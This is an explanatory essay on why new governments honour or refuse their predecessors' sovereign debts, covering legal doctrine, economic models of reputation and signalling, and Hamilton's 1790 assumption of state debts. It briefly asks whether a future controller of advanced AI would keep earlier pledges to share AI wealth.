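# Why new governments honor the debts of the governments they replace, and whether a new controller of advanced AI would

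## What a successor inherits and why paying is a puzzle

Sovereign debt is money that a national government has borrowed. The debt usually remains when a government falls or a country breaks apart or merges with another, so a new government can take office owing money to people it never dealt with. It did not agree to the loans or spend the money, and it may have come to power by fighting those who did. Its creditors, especially foreign ones, can rarely force it to pay. Some successors still pay in full, while others pay part of the debt after years of bargaining or deny that they owe anything.

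With artificial intelligence, too, one party could make a promise that another has to pay for. A company might pledge to share the wealth that advanced AI brings, but a new owner or a government might control the technology by the time the pledge falls due. Nobody has yet seen how such a controller would behave, but governments have been deciding whether to keep their predecessors' promises for more than two centuries.

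### Bonds, default and settlement

Governments borrow largely by selling bonds. A bond is a promise to pay its holder a fixed sum, the face value, on a set date, usually with interest along the way. The holder can sell the bond at the market price. Its yield is the annual return a buyer at that price would earn if the government paid everything it promised.

For example, a government bond might have a face value of $1,000, with one year left to run and $50 of interest due at the end. While investors trust the government, the bond sells for about $1,000 and yields 5 percent. If rebels then seize the capital, the price might drop to $700. The state still owes $1,050 at the end of the year, so a buyer who pays $700 would earn 50 percent if paid in full. If a safe government's bonds yield 5 percent, the spread (the extra yield over a safe borrower's bonds) is 45 percentage points. Buyers who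 do not mind risk, and who expect either full payment or nothing, would offer $700 if they put the chance of payment at 70 percent, because 0.7 × $1,050 ÷ 1.05 = $700. Real prices are harder to interpret because creditors often recover part of what they are owed and most investors want compensation for bearing risk.

Default is a failure to pay on the agreed terms. *Sovereign Debt* (Martinez, Roch and colleagues, 2022), a survey published by the International Monetary Fund, defines legal default as a breach specified in the contract, most often a payment still missing when the grace period ends. Credit-rating agencies also count an offer to replace old bonds with worse ones as default. The choice of definition affects the statistics because, by one count the survey cites, 38 percent of debt restructurings between 1978 and 2010 came before the government had missed any payment. Those took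 12 months to negotiate on average, compared with 60 months for restructurings that followed a missed payment.

Repudiation goes further than default, because the government denies that the debt binds it at all. *The Economics and Law of Sovereign Debt and Default* (Panizza, Sturzenegger and Zettelmeyer, 2009) describes a dispute over Costa Rica's debts that turned partly on this distinction. In 1981 Costa Rica suspended payments to a syndicate of 39 banks. All but one later accepted new terms, and the holdout sued in the United States. An appeals court sided with Costa Rica in 1984, reasoning that the country had only deferred payment while it renegotiated in good faith. The US Department of Justice then objected that the American government did not support a restructuring imposed by one side. In 1985 the court reversed itself, holding that the obligation remained valid regardless of any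 renegotiation. The holdout bank eventually got the same deal as the others.

When disputes of this kind end, most end in a settlement, and the share of the claim that creditors give up is called the haircut. Its size depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a new government offers $600 for the $1,000 bond. Creditors lose 40 percent of face value. If the offer comes after ten years in which $500 of interest has gone unpaid, the full claim is $1,500 and the loss is 60 percent. A speculator who bought the bond for $300 during the revolution has doubled his money. Gelpern and Panizza (2022) point out in *Enough Potential Repudiation* that even face value is an imperfect measure, because it counts only principal. A bond that promises $1,050 in a year with no interest and one that promises $1,000 plus $50 of interest pay the same amount on the same day, yet their face values differ.

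### When the government changes and when the state does

In *The Relevance of Law to Sovereign Debt* (2015), the law professors Weidemaier and Gulati distinguish two kinds of transition. In a government succession, new leaders take power through an election, coup or revolution, but the state continues to exist. In a state succession, responsibility for a territory's foreign relations passes from one state to another, as when a province secedes, a neighbor annexes territory, or a federation dissolves.

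When a government changes, the law starts from the principle that the state is the borrower, so the debt survives with the state. William Howard Taft, the former US president, confirmed this in 1923 as sole arbitrator between Great Britain and Costa Rica. Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, had overthrown the government in January 1917 and ruled until August 1919. The restored government annulled his contracts, and Britain brought claims for the Royal Bank of Canada and an oil company. Taft's opinion, published by the United Nations as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims (Great Britain v. Costa Rica)* (1923), quotes the jurist John Bassett Moore: "though the government changes, the nation remains, with rights and obligations unimpaired." Moore's examples included the French kings Louis XVIII and Louis Philippe, who compensated foreigners, so far as practicable, for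 losses that Napoleon's government had caused. Costa Rica still won against the bank because, as Weidemaier and Gulati explain, the bank had known that the money was for Tinoco's personal use. Later writers built this ground into the doctrine of odious debt.

There is a sensible reason for the rule of continuity. Weidemaier and Gulati expect that if debts lapsed whenever rulers changed, governments could borrow only for short periods and at higher rates. But while borrowers in general gain from the rule, the government in office when the bonds fall due bears the cost of obeying it. Earlier governments can exploit this. Martinez and colleagues note that a government may borrow strategically to constrain successors whose priorities it does not share.

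State succession is much less settled. In 1983 a United Nations conference in Vienna adopted a convention on how states should divide property, archives and debts. It needed fifteen states to take effect, and by August 2009 it had seven, according to Aust's *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of State Property, Archives*. Aust, a former legal adviser in the British diplomatic service, thought the text relied too heavily on "equity" to be a useful guide to a real division. The Yugoslav republics relied mostly on what he calls "old-fashioned horse-trading" and signed an agreement only in 2001, after the fall of Slobodan Milošević. The Czechs and Slovaks had an easier time and split roughly two to one, in line with their populations.

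Parties sometimes dispute whether a transition created a new state or only a new government, because the answer can affect which obligations survive. In 1950, a US federal court rejected the argument that Soviet Russia was a new state and so did not owe a debt that the Provisional Government had contracted in 1917. Serbia later failed in a similar attempt to escape an arbitration clause that its former union with Montenegro had signed.

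### Why creditors can seldom compel payment

If a company announced that it would no longer pay its debts, its creditors would soon take it to court, and the judges could make it hand over assets, restructure or close down. Panizza and colleagues give two reasons why this does not work against a state. Most of a state's assets, including its future tax revenue, are inside its own borders, where it controls the courts and the police, and immunity law protects much of what it holds abroad.

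That protection has shrunk. Until about the mid-twentieth century, a creditor generally could not sue a foreign state without its consent. The United States in 1976 and the United Kingdom in 1978 passed laws that allow suits over commercial dealings, and American courts count issuing bonds as commercial. Collecting on a judgment is harder than winning one, because central bank reserves typically remain out of reach and courts usually treat state-owned companies as separate legal persons that do not owe the state's debts. Weidemaier and Gulati describe the creditor's remedy as a partial embargo, since the debtor must avoid holding commercial assets abroad in its own name.

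Some creditors profit from suing. The Dart family bought $1.4 billion of defaulted Brazilian debt at large discounts, refused the 1993 restructuring that every other creditor accepted, and sued. Brazil settled in 1996 with $52 million in bonds and $25 million in cash for overdue interest, and the Darts did far better than the creditors who had accepted the restructuring. In the past, creditors' governments sometimes used force. Pénet and Flores Zendejas (2021), in *Sovereign Debt Diplomacies*, cite Britain's use of military power against Egypt in 1882 to make it pay defaulted loans. They add that Britain could not have done the same to Virginia or Maryland, which had defaulted on British creditors in the 1840s. So creditors can sometimes enforce payment, but this has depended on who the debtor is and who its allies are.

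Investors still lend heavily to governments despite all this. Martinez and colleagues cite figures showing that governments had more than $45 trillion of debt securities outstanding by the end of 2018. Gelpern and Panizza observe that governments in poor and middle-income countries still borrow far more than theories based on immunity would predict. Observers expected the pandemic to cause dozens of defaults in 2020, but only six governments defaulted, which was still a record.

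Economists usually ask why governments in general repay their debts, but repayment is harder to explain when the government is a successor. A government that borrowed the money at least had the use of it, and would break its own promise by refusing to pay. A successor can say, often truthfully, that the loans paid for the old rulers' palaces or for their war against it.

### Five reasons to pay anyway

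A successor might pay because it wants cheaper loans, because foreign governments will reward it, because its supporters hold the bonds, because it claims to continue the old state, or because it believes debts ought to be paid. These motives can combine, and the first gets most of the attention.

A successor might honor inherited debt to get cheaper loans. Suppose it inherits $10 billion of debt at 5 percent, which costs $500 million a year in interest, and plans to borrow another $20 billion. If honoring the old debt lowers the rate on the new loans from 9 percent to 6, the successor saves $600 million a year and comes out ahead, leaving aside repayment of principal. If it plans to borrow only $5 billion, it saves $150 million and would do better to refuse. The choice depends on how much the successor wants to borrow and how far lenders judge it by its treatment of someone else's debts,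 which models of reputation try to explain. However, Panizza and colleagues found limited support for the idea that the threat of exclusion from capital markets sustains sovereign debt, and defaulters appeared to regain market access faster after the crises around the turn of the century than in earlier decades.

Foreign governments, unlike lenders, can recognize a new regime, trade with it or lift sanctions against it, and a regime with no wish to borrow may still want all three. But their support for bondholders varies. Pénet and Flores Zendejas describe how creditor states weigh private claims against their own aims, and contrast the forbearance that creditors showed Germany and Japan after the Second World War with the harsh terms they later set for Greece. Panizza and colleagues found limited evidence that outside sanctions explain repayment, though they surveyed sovereign borrowers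 in general, most of which were already recognized.

They found more support for the idea that default does harm at home. Banks, pension funds and savers often hold their own government's bonds, and hurting them can lose a ruler its backing or set off a banking crisis. *The Political Economy of Sovereign Default* starts from the need of self-interested governments to keep loyal groups of supporters. This may help explain why many governments have defaulted with fairly little debt, while some with a great deal of it go on paying. A ruler also cannot easily pay only its supporters, because bonds change hands and the government often does not know who owns them. But if the bondholders backed the old regime, a successor's refusal to pay them may be popular with the people who brought it to power.

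A new government may also pay because it wants to be treated as the same state as before. If it claims its predecessor's property and standing on the basis of continuity, it has trouble disowning the debts. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, under Milošević, insisted that it continued the old socialist federation, as Russia had continued the Soviet Union, and was not one successor among several. Aust blames this stance for much of the delay in the settlement talks. A revolutionary government that wants to found something new doesn't have this reason to pay, and may prefer to break with the past.

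Moral conviction is the hardest of the five to observe. Lawyers have a maxim for it, *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept), and a successor may sincerely believe that a country's promises still bind it after its rulers change. Moral conviction can also be a reason not to pay. Pénet and Flores Zendejas open their book with the command in Deuteronomy that creditors forgive debts every seventh year, and a people emerging from a dictatorship may think it plainly wrong to pay for the dictator's loans. Leaders who pay for material reasons are likely to talk about honor as well, so their speeches are weak evidence of conviction. A government that paid when it had nothing to lose by refusing would be better evidence.

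### Three questions to ask of every case

The fact that a successor paid doesn't alone show which of these reasons led it to pay, or whether it had any choice. Three questions help narrow this down.

How far a new government honored an old debt depends partly on what share of the claim it paid. A government that pays 5 percent of an old claim to settle it has done something quite different from one that takes over the whole debt. To interpret that share, readers also need to know whether the claim includes unpaid interest and when the money arrived, because a dollar in thirty years is worth much less than a dollar now.

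The benefits a successor received in return for paying can help explain why it paid. New loans at lower rates would fit the borrowing motive, particularly if the successor went on to borrow heavily. Diplomatic recognition, a trade agreement or the loyalty of rich citizens would suggest a different bargain. The timing of these benefits also helps identify the motive, though interest rates may fall after a debt settlement more because of peace or an economic recovery than because of the settlement itself.

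The most informative cases are those in which the successor had the money to pay and could have refused. Egypt in 1882 faced British military power, so its payments are weak evidence of what a free government would have chosen. Nor is every missed payment a refusal, since a ruler who fully meant to pay would still default if the treasury were empty.

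## Models of why a new ruler would pay an old ruler's debt

Economists have studied the wish for cheaper loans in more detail than any other reason a successor might have to pay. In their models, a government has a few traits, such as how much it cares about the future or whether it can save abroad, and it pays its debts only if it gains by doing so. In the early models, a single government borrows and then decides whether to repay. In later ones, the government can change and lenders are unsure what kind they are dealing with, which is closer to a successor's situation.

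### The threat of losing future loans

Eaton and Gersovitz (1981), in *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue*, asked what could deter a government from defaulting when courts cannot. They described a country whose income alternates between good years and bad. It borrows in bad years to maintain consumption and repays in good ones. If it defaults, lenders never lend to it again. Defaulting in a good year lets the country keep the money, but it must then get through every later bad year without loans. It repays as long as losing access to loans would hurt it more than keeping the money would help.

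The gain from defaulting grows with the size of the debt and the loss does not, so at some level of debt the two are equal. Lenders who know the country well will lend only up to that level, which Eaton and Gersovitz call a credit ceiling. In the simple case, the ceiling is higher for countries whose incomes swing more, because a country with very bad years loses the most by defaulting. If several bad years can come in a row, larger swings also make default more tempting, so they could raise or lower the ceiling. Lenders cannot replace the ceiling with a higher interest rate, because a government that does not intend to repay does not care what rate it has promised.

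On this theory, a government that plans to borrow for a few years and never again will stop paying as soon as its repayments exceed its new loans, and lenders who foresee this will refuse to lend to it. Eaton and Gersovitz suspected that fast-growing countries have a milder version of this problem, because they may not expect to need credit later. A new government that does not plan to borrow likewise has little reason to pay its predecessor's debts.

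A new government's reason to pay also depends on whether the old one was paying on time. If it was, the new government can keep the country's access to credit by continuing to pay, and faces the same choice the old one did. If the old government defaulted, then under the theory lenders have already cut the country off permanently, so the new government would gain nothing by paying. The theory therefore doesn't explain why real governments often settle old defaults.

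### Why the threat fails if a defaulter can save

A country can also prepare for bad years by saving in good ones. Eaton and Gersovitz thought a defaulter would find this hard, because creditors might seize its deposits abroad. It might have to hold gold, which earns no interest, or build irrigation dams. Bulow and Rogoff (1989), in *Sovereign Debt: Is to Forgive to Forget?*, showed how much Eaton and Gersovitz's argument depends on this difficulty.

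Suppose that loans and deposits both carry 5 percent interest, and that a government borrows 100 in each bad year and repays 105 in the good year that follows. One good year, it keeps the 105 it owes, deposits 95 in a foreign bank, and has 10 left to spend. By the next bad year, the deposit has grown to about 100, which replaces the loan the government would have taken out. It can do the same in every later good year, so lenders who expect this will not make the first loan.

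A government can't predict when harvests will fail, but besides saving, it can buy contracts that pay out in bad times. *Models of Sovereign Debt* (Cole and Kehoe 1997) explains that Bulow and Rogoff assume any government can buy such contracts and earn the market return on its savings, regardless of its past behavior. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that a reputation for repaying cannot support loans to small countries under those conditions. Creditors must instead be able to punish a defaulter directly, for example by interfering with its trade.

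The argument is weaker for a successor than for a settled government, because it works only for a country with money to save. Many new rulers take over an empty treasury after a war or economic collapse, so they need a loan before they can save anything. The argument also requires that deposits abroad be safe from the old creditors, as central bank reserves mostly are. A successor with ample savings and a safe place to keep them has much less to fear from lenders.

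### When distrust spreads beyond lenders

Cole and Kehoe accepted that a defaulter can save abroad, but not that only sanctions can make it pay. They thought the evidence for large sanctions was weak, at least in the twentieth century, so they looked for something else that a defaulter might lose.

In this model, a government is either honest or normal. An honest government hates breaking a contract so much that it never does, while a normal one breaks contracts whenever it gains by doing so. Outsiders cannot tell which type a government is, but they think there is at least a slight chance that it is honest. A single default proves that it is not, and then nobody trusts it with anything. Everyone expects a normal government to cheat in the last period of the game. Once it is known to be normal, it has no reputation to protect in the period before, so people expect it to cheat then too, and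 the same reasoning applies to each earlier period back to the present. A normal government therefore has a reason to behave like an honest one as long as people's trust is worth more to it than the money it would save by defaulting.

With loans alone, trust is worth too little, just as Bulow and Rogoff found. Adding a second group of lenders doesn't help, because it doubles what the government would gain by defaulting along with what it would lose. What does help is a relationship that pays off every year and that savings cannot replace. Cole and Kehoe use workers who put in effort first and rely on the government to pay them afterwards. Oil companies that drill wells, or shopkeepers who rely on the government not to tax away their profits, would do as well. The government repays its loan if

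ρ < (βA − ω)N × (1 − βʲ)/(1 − β).

Here ρ is the repayment due, N is the number of projects, A is what each project produces, ω is what each worker gives up by making the effort, and β is the government's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a gain one period from now relative to the same gain today. j is the number of periods for which trust remains worth protecting. The right-hand side grows with j, so a modest yearly gain can support a large debt if the government expects to need people's trust for long enough.

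Cole and Kehoe give the example of Peru, where Alan García became president in 1985 and inherited a heavy foreign debt. He immediately limited payments to 10 percent of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies. Capital flight accelerated, although smaller debt payments should have left the government with less need to take anyone's property. In 1987 García announced a plan to nationalize banks and insurers. The episode fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because García revoked the oil contracts in the same period as he limited debt payments, and investors may have been reacting only to the revoked contracts.

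The theory gives a successor a reason to pay even if it never wants another loan, because investors and allies may be watching. Cole and Kehoe also model two countries that have promised to help each other in war. However, distrust spreads only if outsiders take a default as a sign of the government's character, and Cole and Kehoe concede that some kinds of doubt would not spread this way. A new government that rejects a dictator's loans but keeps its own contracts might persuade investors that it is selective rather than dishonest. So it matters a good deal whether lenders blame a default on the ruler or on the state.

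### Settling an old default to show a change of character

In these theories a government acts as one continuous borrower. Cole, Dow and English instead built their model around a change of government in *Default, Settlement, and Signalling* (1994, published in the *International Economic Review* in 1995). They laid out the details in a 1989 draft, *Resumption of Lending in a Reputational Model of Sovereign Debt*. It bothered them that in Eaton and Gersovitz's theory defaulters never pay anything on the old debt and are shut out of borrowing for an arbitrary length of time. In practice most defaulters eventually pay something, and some wait a few years for new loans while others wait decades.

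The model has one country, many competing banks and two types of government. A stable government is likely to survive from one period to the next, and an unstable one is less likely to. Both care about what the people consume, but only while they stay in power, so a government that expects to fall soon acts impatiently. A government's effective discount factor is the ordinary one multiplied by its chance of survival. If the ordinary factor is 0.96, a government with a 99 percent chance of lasting the year has an effective factor of about 0.95, and one with a 52 percent chance has an effective factor of about 0.5.

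When a government falls, the type of the next one is random, though a country with a stable government is more likely to have one in the next period too. Banks see whether the country repays its loans, but not how much it has borrowed from other banks, what type of government it has, or when the type changes. Cole and colleagues focus on the case in which a stable government borrows what it can profitably invest and repays, while an unstable one borrows as much as it can and defaults.

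After a default, the banks conclude that the government is unstable and stop lending. Lending can resume with time, as it becomes more likely that a stable government has taken over. The banks then charge a high interest rate, which falls once the country has repaid. A stable successor can try to borrow sooner by paying part of its predecessor's debt. If the payment convinces the banks that it is stable, they will lend in the next period. Economists call such a payment a signal. Once banks expect stable governments to settle, waiting no longer restores lending, because a government that still hasn't paid must be unstable, however long ago the default was.

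The payment must be more than an unstable government would give for the chance to borrow and default once more, or both types would pay and the banks would learn nothing. It must also be large enough to deter a stable government from repeatedly defaulting and paying to regain credit. But it cannot exceed what renewed credit is worth to a stable government, or nobody would pay it. Sometimes no amount meets all these conditions. For example, if unstable governments are very short-lived, a tiny payment is enough to identify a stable one, but it may be too small to deter the stable government from defaulting. Cole and colleagues think lenders probably fall back on waiting in such cases.

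When several payments would each distinguish a stable government from an unstable one, Cole and colleagues argue for the smallest. Suppose an unstable government would never pay more than 10, banks demand 20, and a new government offers 11. Only a stable government could gain by making that offer, so the banks should believe the government is stable, and they have no reason to hold out for 20. Unexpectedly, this means unpaid interest doesn't affect the settlement. A successor pays just enough to distinguish itself from an unstable government, and that amount is the same five years after a default as fifty years after.

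Cole and colleagues also point out that an austerity program, or anything else that hurts now and brings credit later, could serve the same purpose as paying the old creditors. A settlement has the practical advantage of being easy for lenders to see. Still, the model explains why a successor would do something painful, but only loosely explains why it would pay this particular debt.

The draft also assumes that loans last for one period and that the type of government cannot change between borrowing and repayment. Cole and colleagues chose this timing to avoid the question of whether a short-sighted successor might repay its predecessor's loan in order to default on a bigger one. This narrows the model's reach, because a government in it can inherit an old default but never a loan in good standing.

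### An illustration with numbers

Imagine two new governments, each of which inherits a default. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that renewed access to credit would be worth 2 a year to either of them, starting next year. With a discount factor of *d*, the present value of this access is

2*d* + 2*d*² + 2*d*³ + … = 2*d*/(1 − *d*).

Access is worth 38 to a patient government with *d* = 0.95, but only 2 to an impatient one with *d* = 0.5. The patient government would therefore pay any settlement between 2 and 38, and the impatient one would refuse it. If the old debt was 100, a settlement of 3 percent is enough to tell them apart. Neither government would pay the full 100, and creditors who held out for it would get nothing.

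So far both governments would repay their new loans. Now suppose the impatient one plans to borrow 10 as soon as it has settled, and then default. A settlement of 3 would leave it a profit of 7, so it would pay, and lenders could no longer tell which government they were facing. Only a settlement above 10 would deter it, so the informative range shrinks from 2–38 to 10–38. If the loan arrived a year after the settlement, as it does in the draft by Cole and colleagues, the impatient government would value it at only 5, and any settlement above 5 would deter it.

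The patient government could also be tempted to default if it could always regain access to credit by paying 3. It could default on a loan of 10, go without credit for a year and then settle. That would cost it 5 next year (the payment of 3 and the lost access worth 2), or 4.75 in today's terms, which is less than the 10 it would keep. If settling cost 12, defaulting would cost 13.3 in today's terms, which is more than the 10.

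If the patient government wanted to borrow so little that access to credit was worth 0.2 a year to it instead of 2, it would pay at most 3.8 to settle. An impatient government that hoped to borrow 10 at once would pay that much too, so lenders could not tell from a settlement which kind of government they faced.

### How well the history fits

Cole and colleagues compared their model with defaults in the Americas from the 1820s to the 1930s. Nine American states defaulted in the early 1840s, and seven eventually settled, although British lenders had few ways to hurt them. A boycott of one state would have failed because its goods could travel through another, and the British foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, held that investors in foreign bonds acted at their own risk. In 1847 the London *Times* predicted that the people of Indiana would one day be "rich enough to buy a character", which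 is close to the model's idea. Minnesota, which defaulted later, settled at fifty cents on the dollar in 1881 and sold new bonds within a year.

Honduras fits the prediction about small payments. It stopped paying in the early 1870s, and in 1926 it agreed to pay £1.2 million over thirty years to settle more than £30 million of principal and unpaid interest. That is about 4 percent of the claim, before adjusting for the delay. Two years later Honduras borrowed $1.5 million abroad and repaid it.

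The closest of these cases to a state succession fits less well. Gran Colombia, a federation in northern South America, borrowed in the 1820s, defaulted in 1826 and later broke up. Its successors divided a debt of £6.75 million plus unpaid interest. Colombia took half, Venezuela 28.5 percent and Ecuador 21.5 percent. Colombia reached a lasting settlement in 1861 and borrowed £200,000 two years later, but found no buyers in London when it tried to raise £7.5 million in 1866. Ecuador settled in the mid-1850s and defaulted again in 1868 without borrowing abroad in between.

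Costa Rica is another awkward case, as Cole and colleagues acknowledge. It settled in 1885 and paid on the new bonds for ten years, but issued no more. After two further defaults, it borrowed again in 1911 under an agreement that let the bankers' representative collect its customs duties if it stopped paying. This looks more like the direct enforcement that Bulow and Rogoff had in mind. Most Latin American countries that defaulted during the Great Depression settled in the 1940s and 1950s, but do not appear to have regained access to private lenders. Cole and colleagues suggest that settling may have helped them borrow from foreign governments and the World Bank.

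Even a settlement that came shortly before new loans may not have worked as a signal. The old bondholders may have been able to block new loans until the country paid them, in which case it may have settled to get the block lifted. Or the country may have grown richer, which would have made it both more able to settle and a safer borrower. The case histories show that defaulters usually settled before they borrowed again, but they don't show what lenders learned from the settlement.

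### Reputation that recovers with time

Amador and Phelan (2018), in *Reputation and Sovereign Default*, also assume that control of a country switches at random between two types of government, and that lenders observe neither the type nor the switches. One type cannot default, while the other is opportunistic and can default at any moment. The bonds are long-term, unlike the loans in the model of Cole and colleagues, so a new government can inherit debt that its predecessor was still paying. A country's reputation is the probability lenders assign to its government being the type that cannot default.

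A default wipes out the debt and reduces the country's reputation to zero. The country can sell new bonds right away, but at a high interest rate. Without another default, its reputation gradually improves, its interest rate falls and it can carry more debt. An opportunistic government copies the borrowing of a reliable one during this period and then defaults at a random time. If the country goes long enough without a default, lenders become certain that the government is reliable. Amador and Phelan call this moment the graduation date. Similarly, economists observe that countries that default repeatedly pay high interest on fairly small debts and need decades of good conduct to win lenders' trust.

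Lenders in the model break even on average, although the opportunistic governments never pay back more than they receive in new loans. The reliable governments that come later make up the difference by paying for their opportunistic predecessors' borrowing. They do so only because Amador and Phelan assume that they cannot default, so the model doesn't explain why a government would choose to bear that cost.

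It does help explain when lenders learn something from a payment. Suppose a country owes more than its reputation can support, perhaps because of a sudden loss of income. Lenders then think it may default at once. If it keeps paying, its reputation rises sharply, because an opportunistic government would have been fairly likely to stop. By the same logic, a new ruler who keeps paying a debt that everyone expected him to reject would gain more credibility than one who was expected to pay.

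In Amador and Phelan's model, no old debt is left to settle after a default, so a defaulter can recover only by paying its new bonds for long enough. In the signalling model of Cole and colleagues, a defaulter can recover only by settling its old debt. The better fit for a successor depends largely on whether it inherits bonds that are still being paid or bonds that have long been in default.

### What the models leave out

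In all these models, lenders form beliefs and offer loans but do not bargain. Another 1989 paper by Bulow and Rogoff, *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt*, treats part-payment as the result of bargaining. Cole and colleagues objected that bargainers should reach agreement quickly, which makes exclusions that last for decades hard to explain. But bargaining could well affect the size of the settlement. In the numerical illustration, the lowest settlement that works is just over 10, and the patient government would pay up to 38 if it had to. Creditors who guessed how much it would pay and could act together might get much more than the minimum. Signalling can explain why there is a settlement, but it does not determine how creditors and the successor split the gains.

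The lenders in these models are also mostly private banks or investors who can stop lending to a country. Arellano and Barreto (2025) found in *Official Sovereign Debt* that official lenders hold more than half of emerging markets' sovereign debt, and that official lending tends to rise during defaults. A successor that can borrow from friendly governments or international institutions has less to gain by satisfying bondholders, unless those lenders make it a condition of their help.

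It is also not certain which hidden trait lenders are trying to detect. In *What does Sovereign Borrowing Signal?*, Lu and Qu (2025) compared three candidates: how patient a government is, how costly default would be for it, and what it knows about the country's economic future. In data on twenty advanced economies from 2000 to 2020, they found a pattern in credit ratings that, in their model, only hidden knowledge of the economic future could produce. They studied new borrowing by rich countries, not settlements of old debt, but their result is a reason not to assume that patience is the trait lenders look for. Fourakis (2022) found that investors also revise their view of a country's default risk after surprises in its budget deficit or inflation. A successor that settled its old debts and then ran unexpectedly large deficits could therefore lose much of the credibility it had gained.

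The signalling model includes little domestic politics. Its government cares about an average citizen, so it has no local bondholders whose support it needs and no followers who hate the old regime. Settling the debt is meant to show that the government is stable, but its stability may depend on those groups. If a revolutionary government's supporters would turn against it for paying the old rulers' creditors, the payment would make it less stable, and lenders would be wrong to find it reassuring.

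Cole and colleagues also assume that lenders cannot see when the government changes, though they admit that some revolutions are visible. After a visible revolution, lenders know the defaulter is gone, and they may lend without a settlement if they think most new governments are stable. If they are unsure how long the new one will last, a payment can still help persuade them to lend.

Finally, a successor can gain more than credit by paying the old debt. Suppose foreign governments offer diplomatic recognition or a trade agreement to any new ruler who settles. If this is worth 12 to the impatient government in the illustration, and it comes at once, that government will pay 11 even if it never borrows again. Both types now settle at that price, so lenders learn nothing from the payment about whether the new government will repay them.

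## The United States in 1790: Hamilton takes over the states' debts

The American states fought their war of independence largely on credit, and the government that had borrowed the money could not repay it. Under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that joined the thirteen states until 1789, Congress could ask the states for money but could not tax anyone or punish a state that sent nothing. The Constitution that replaced the Articles gave the federal government the power to tax. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, wanted to use tax revenue to pay the old government's creditors. He also wanted the federal government to take over the states' war debts, which no law required it to do.

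### The debts and what they sold for

*Alexander Hamilton's Market Based Debt Reduction Plan* (Garber 1991) gives Hamilton's estimates for the start of 1790. The federal government owed about $11.7 million abroad, more than half of it to France, and $40.4 million at home, including $13 million of unpaid interest. The states owed roughly another $26.6 million.

The old Congress had treated its lenders unequally. It never missed a payment to the commercial lenders of Amsterdam, and it borrowed from them again in 1787 and 1788. By 1790 the country was up to six years behind on its interest to France. Creditors at home had mostly received either nothing or more certificates as interest. American credit was running out even in Amsterdam. *The Net Asset Position of the U.S. National Government, 1784-1802* (Grubb 2005) quotes an October 1787 letter in which James Madison told Thomas Jefferson that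 any new loan would probably expose the country to a charge of "premeditated deception".

In January 1788, while the states were debating whether to ratify the Constitution, buyers offered less than $12 for federal certificates with a face value of $100. They offered $23 in April 1789, as the new government took office, and $37.50 in January 1790. State debt was cheaper. In May 1790, $100 of debt cost $18 if Virginia had issued it, $12.50 if Massachusetts had, and $7.50 if North Carolina had.

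### What the Constitution required

Article VI of the Constitution made the Confederation's debts "as valid against the United States under this Constitution, as under the Confederation." This ruled out repudiation, but it set no date or terms for payment, and under the Confederation most creditors had gone unpaid. The clause covered only the debts of the United States. The states kept their own legislatures and taxes, and they still owed what they had borrowed. Hamilton could have left those debts to the states without breaking any federal promise.

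The new government was on unusually good terms with the old one. George Washington, now president, had commanded the army that much of the borrowing paid for, and Hamilton had been his aide. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a hostile successor would behave, but it shows what a friendly one did when its creditors could not force it to pay.

### Hamilton's reasons

In *The First Report on Public Credit*, sent to Congress in January 1790, Hamilton called the debt "the price of liberty" and argued that the country had a moral duty to pay it. He also expected that paying it would help the economy. If people trusted government bonds, they would use them as money in a country short of coin. More money would lower interest rates for the government and everyone else, help trade, and raise the price of farmland, which he thought had fallen by 25 to 50 percent in most states since the Revolution.

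Garber finds that, across his writings on debt, Hamilton's main reason for honoring it was the need to borrow in wartime. During the Revolution he had seen the army nearly break up because it could not get supplies on credit. A country that wanted to borrow in its next war would have to earn lenders' trust beforehand. War corresponds to the bad years in Eaton and Gersovitz's model, and a weak new country could reasonably expect to need wartime loans.

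These reasons explain why Hamilton wanted to pay federal debts, but he had separate arguments for taking over the states' debts. He pointed out that if the states' creditors were going to be paid, taxpayers would bear the same total cost whichever government paid them. But if fourteen governments had to raise the money, they would compete for the few good sources of revenue. The Constitution reserved the best of these, duties on imports, for the federal government, so state creditors would probably do worse than federal ones, resent it, and work against federal taxes. If the Treasury paid them all, he wrote, "their interest will be the same", and they would support the taxes that paid them. Hamilton also thought taking over the states' debts was fair, since the states had borrowed for the same war.

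*Les États-Unis naguère, l'Europe aujourd'hui* (Sargent and Le Cacheux 2012), the text of the economist Thomas Sargent's Nobel lecture, describes assumption (the takeover of the states' debts) as part of a grand bargain that turned the states' creditors into advocates of ample federal taxes. An essay published by the Hoover Institution leaves open whether Hamilton's appeal to fairness was sincere or a cover for winning the creditors' support. If he mainly wanted political support, the episode resembles cases in which a ruler pays because supporters hold the bonds, but Hamilton was gaining new supporters by taking on the debts owed to them.

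### Whether speculators should get the full price

Soldiers and suppliers had accepted many of the federal certificates in place of money, and a good number had sold them cheaply. Some critics wanted Congress to pay original holders more than people who had bought certificates later, a policy known as discrimination. In the version Hamilton describes, an original holder would receive a certificate's full value, while a buyer would receive only what he had paid, plus interest. Some people also wanted the original holder to receive the rest of a sold certificate's value. Madison, by then a congressman from Virginia, proposed a plan of this kind, under which the buyer would receive the highest market price and the original holder the rest.

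Suppose a soldier had sold a $100 certificate for $15, and the highest market price since then had been $50. Madison's plan would give $50 to the buyer, who would more than triple his money, and $50 to the soldier. Hamilton's would give the buyer the whole claim and leave the soldier to pay taxes toward it. The government would owe $100 either way, so the two men agreed that it should pay but disagreed about whom. Garber cites a *Pennsylvania Gazette* article that dwelt on soldiers' widows and orphans, who would have to pay heavy taxes to enrich speculators.

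Hamilton conceded that people who had sold out of necessity had a hard case, but he thought their complaint was against the government, which had failed to pay them, not against the buyers. The certificates were transferable by design, so that a holder who needed money could sell and the buyer would have the same claim as the seller. If the government refused to honor that claim, it would break its contract. Buyers had also taken a real risk, since payment depended, he wrote, on "little less than a revolution in government". He doubted that anyone could fairly apply a rule that distinguished original holders from buyers, because some holders had sold to invest in something better, and others had sold in an emergency and later bought replacements.

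He also called discrimination ruinous to public credit. An investor buying a new bond needs to know that he can sell it later, and he'll get a poor price if the next buyer fears losing part of the claim. This argument is strong even for someone who sympathizes with the soldiers. The House rejected Madison's proposal, and the final law paid whoever held a certificate. Hamilton later doubted that buyers had held even a third of the debt when Congress began debating it, but he had an obvious interest in a low figure.

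### States that had already paid

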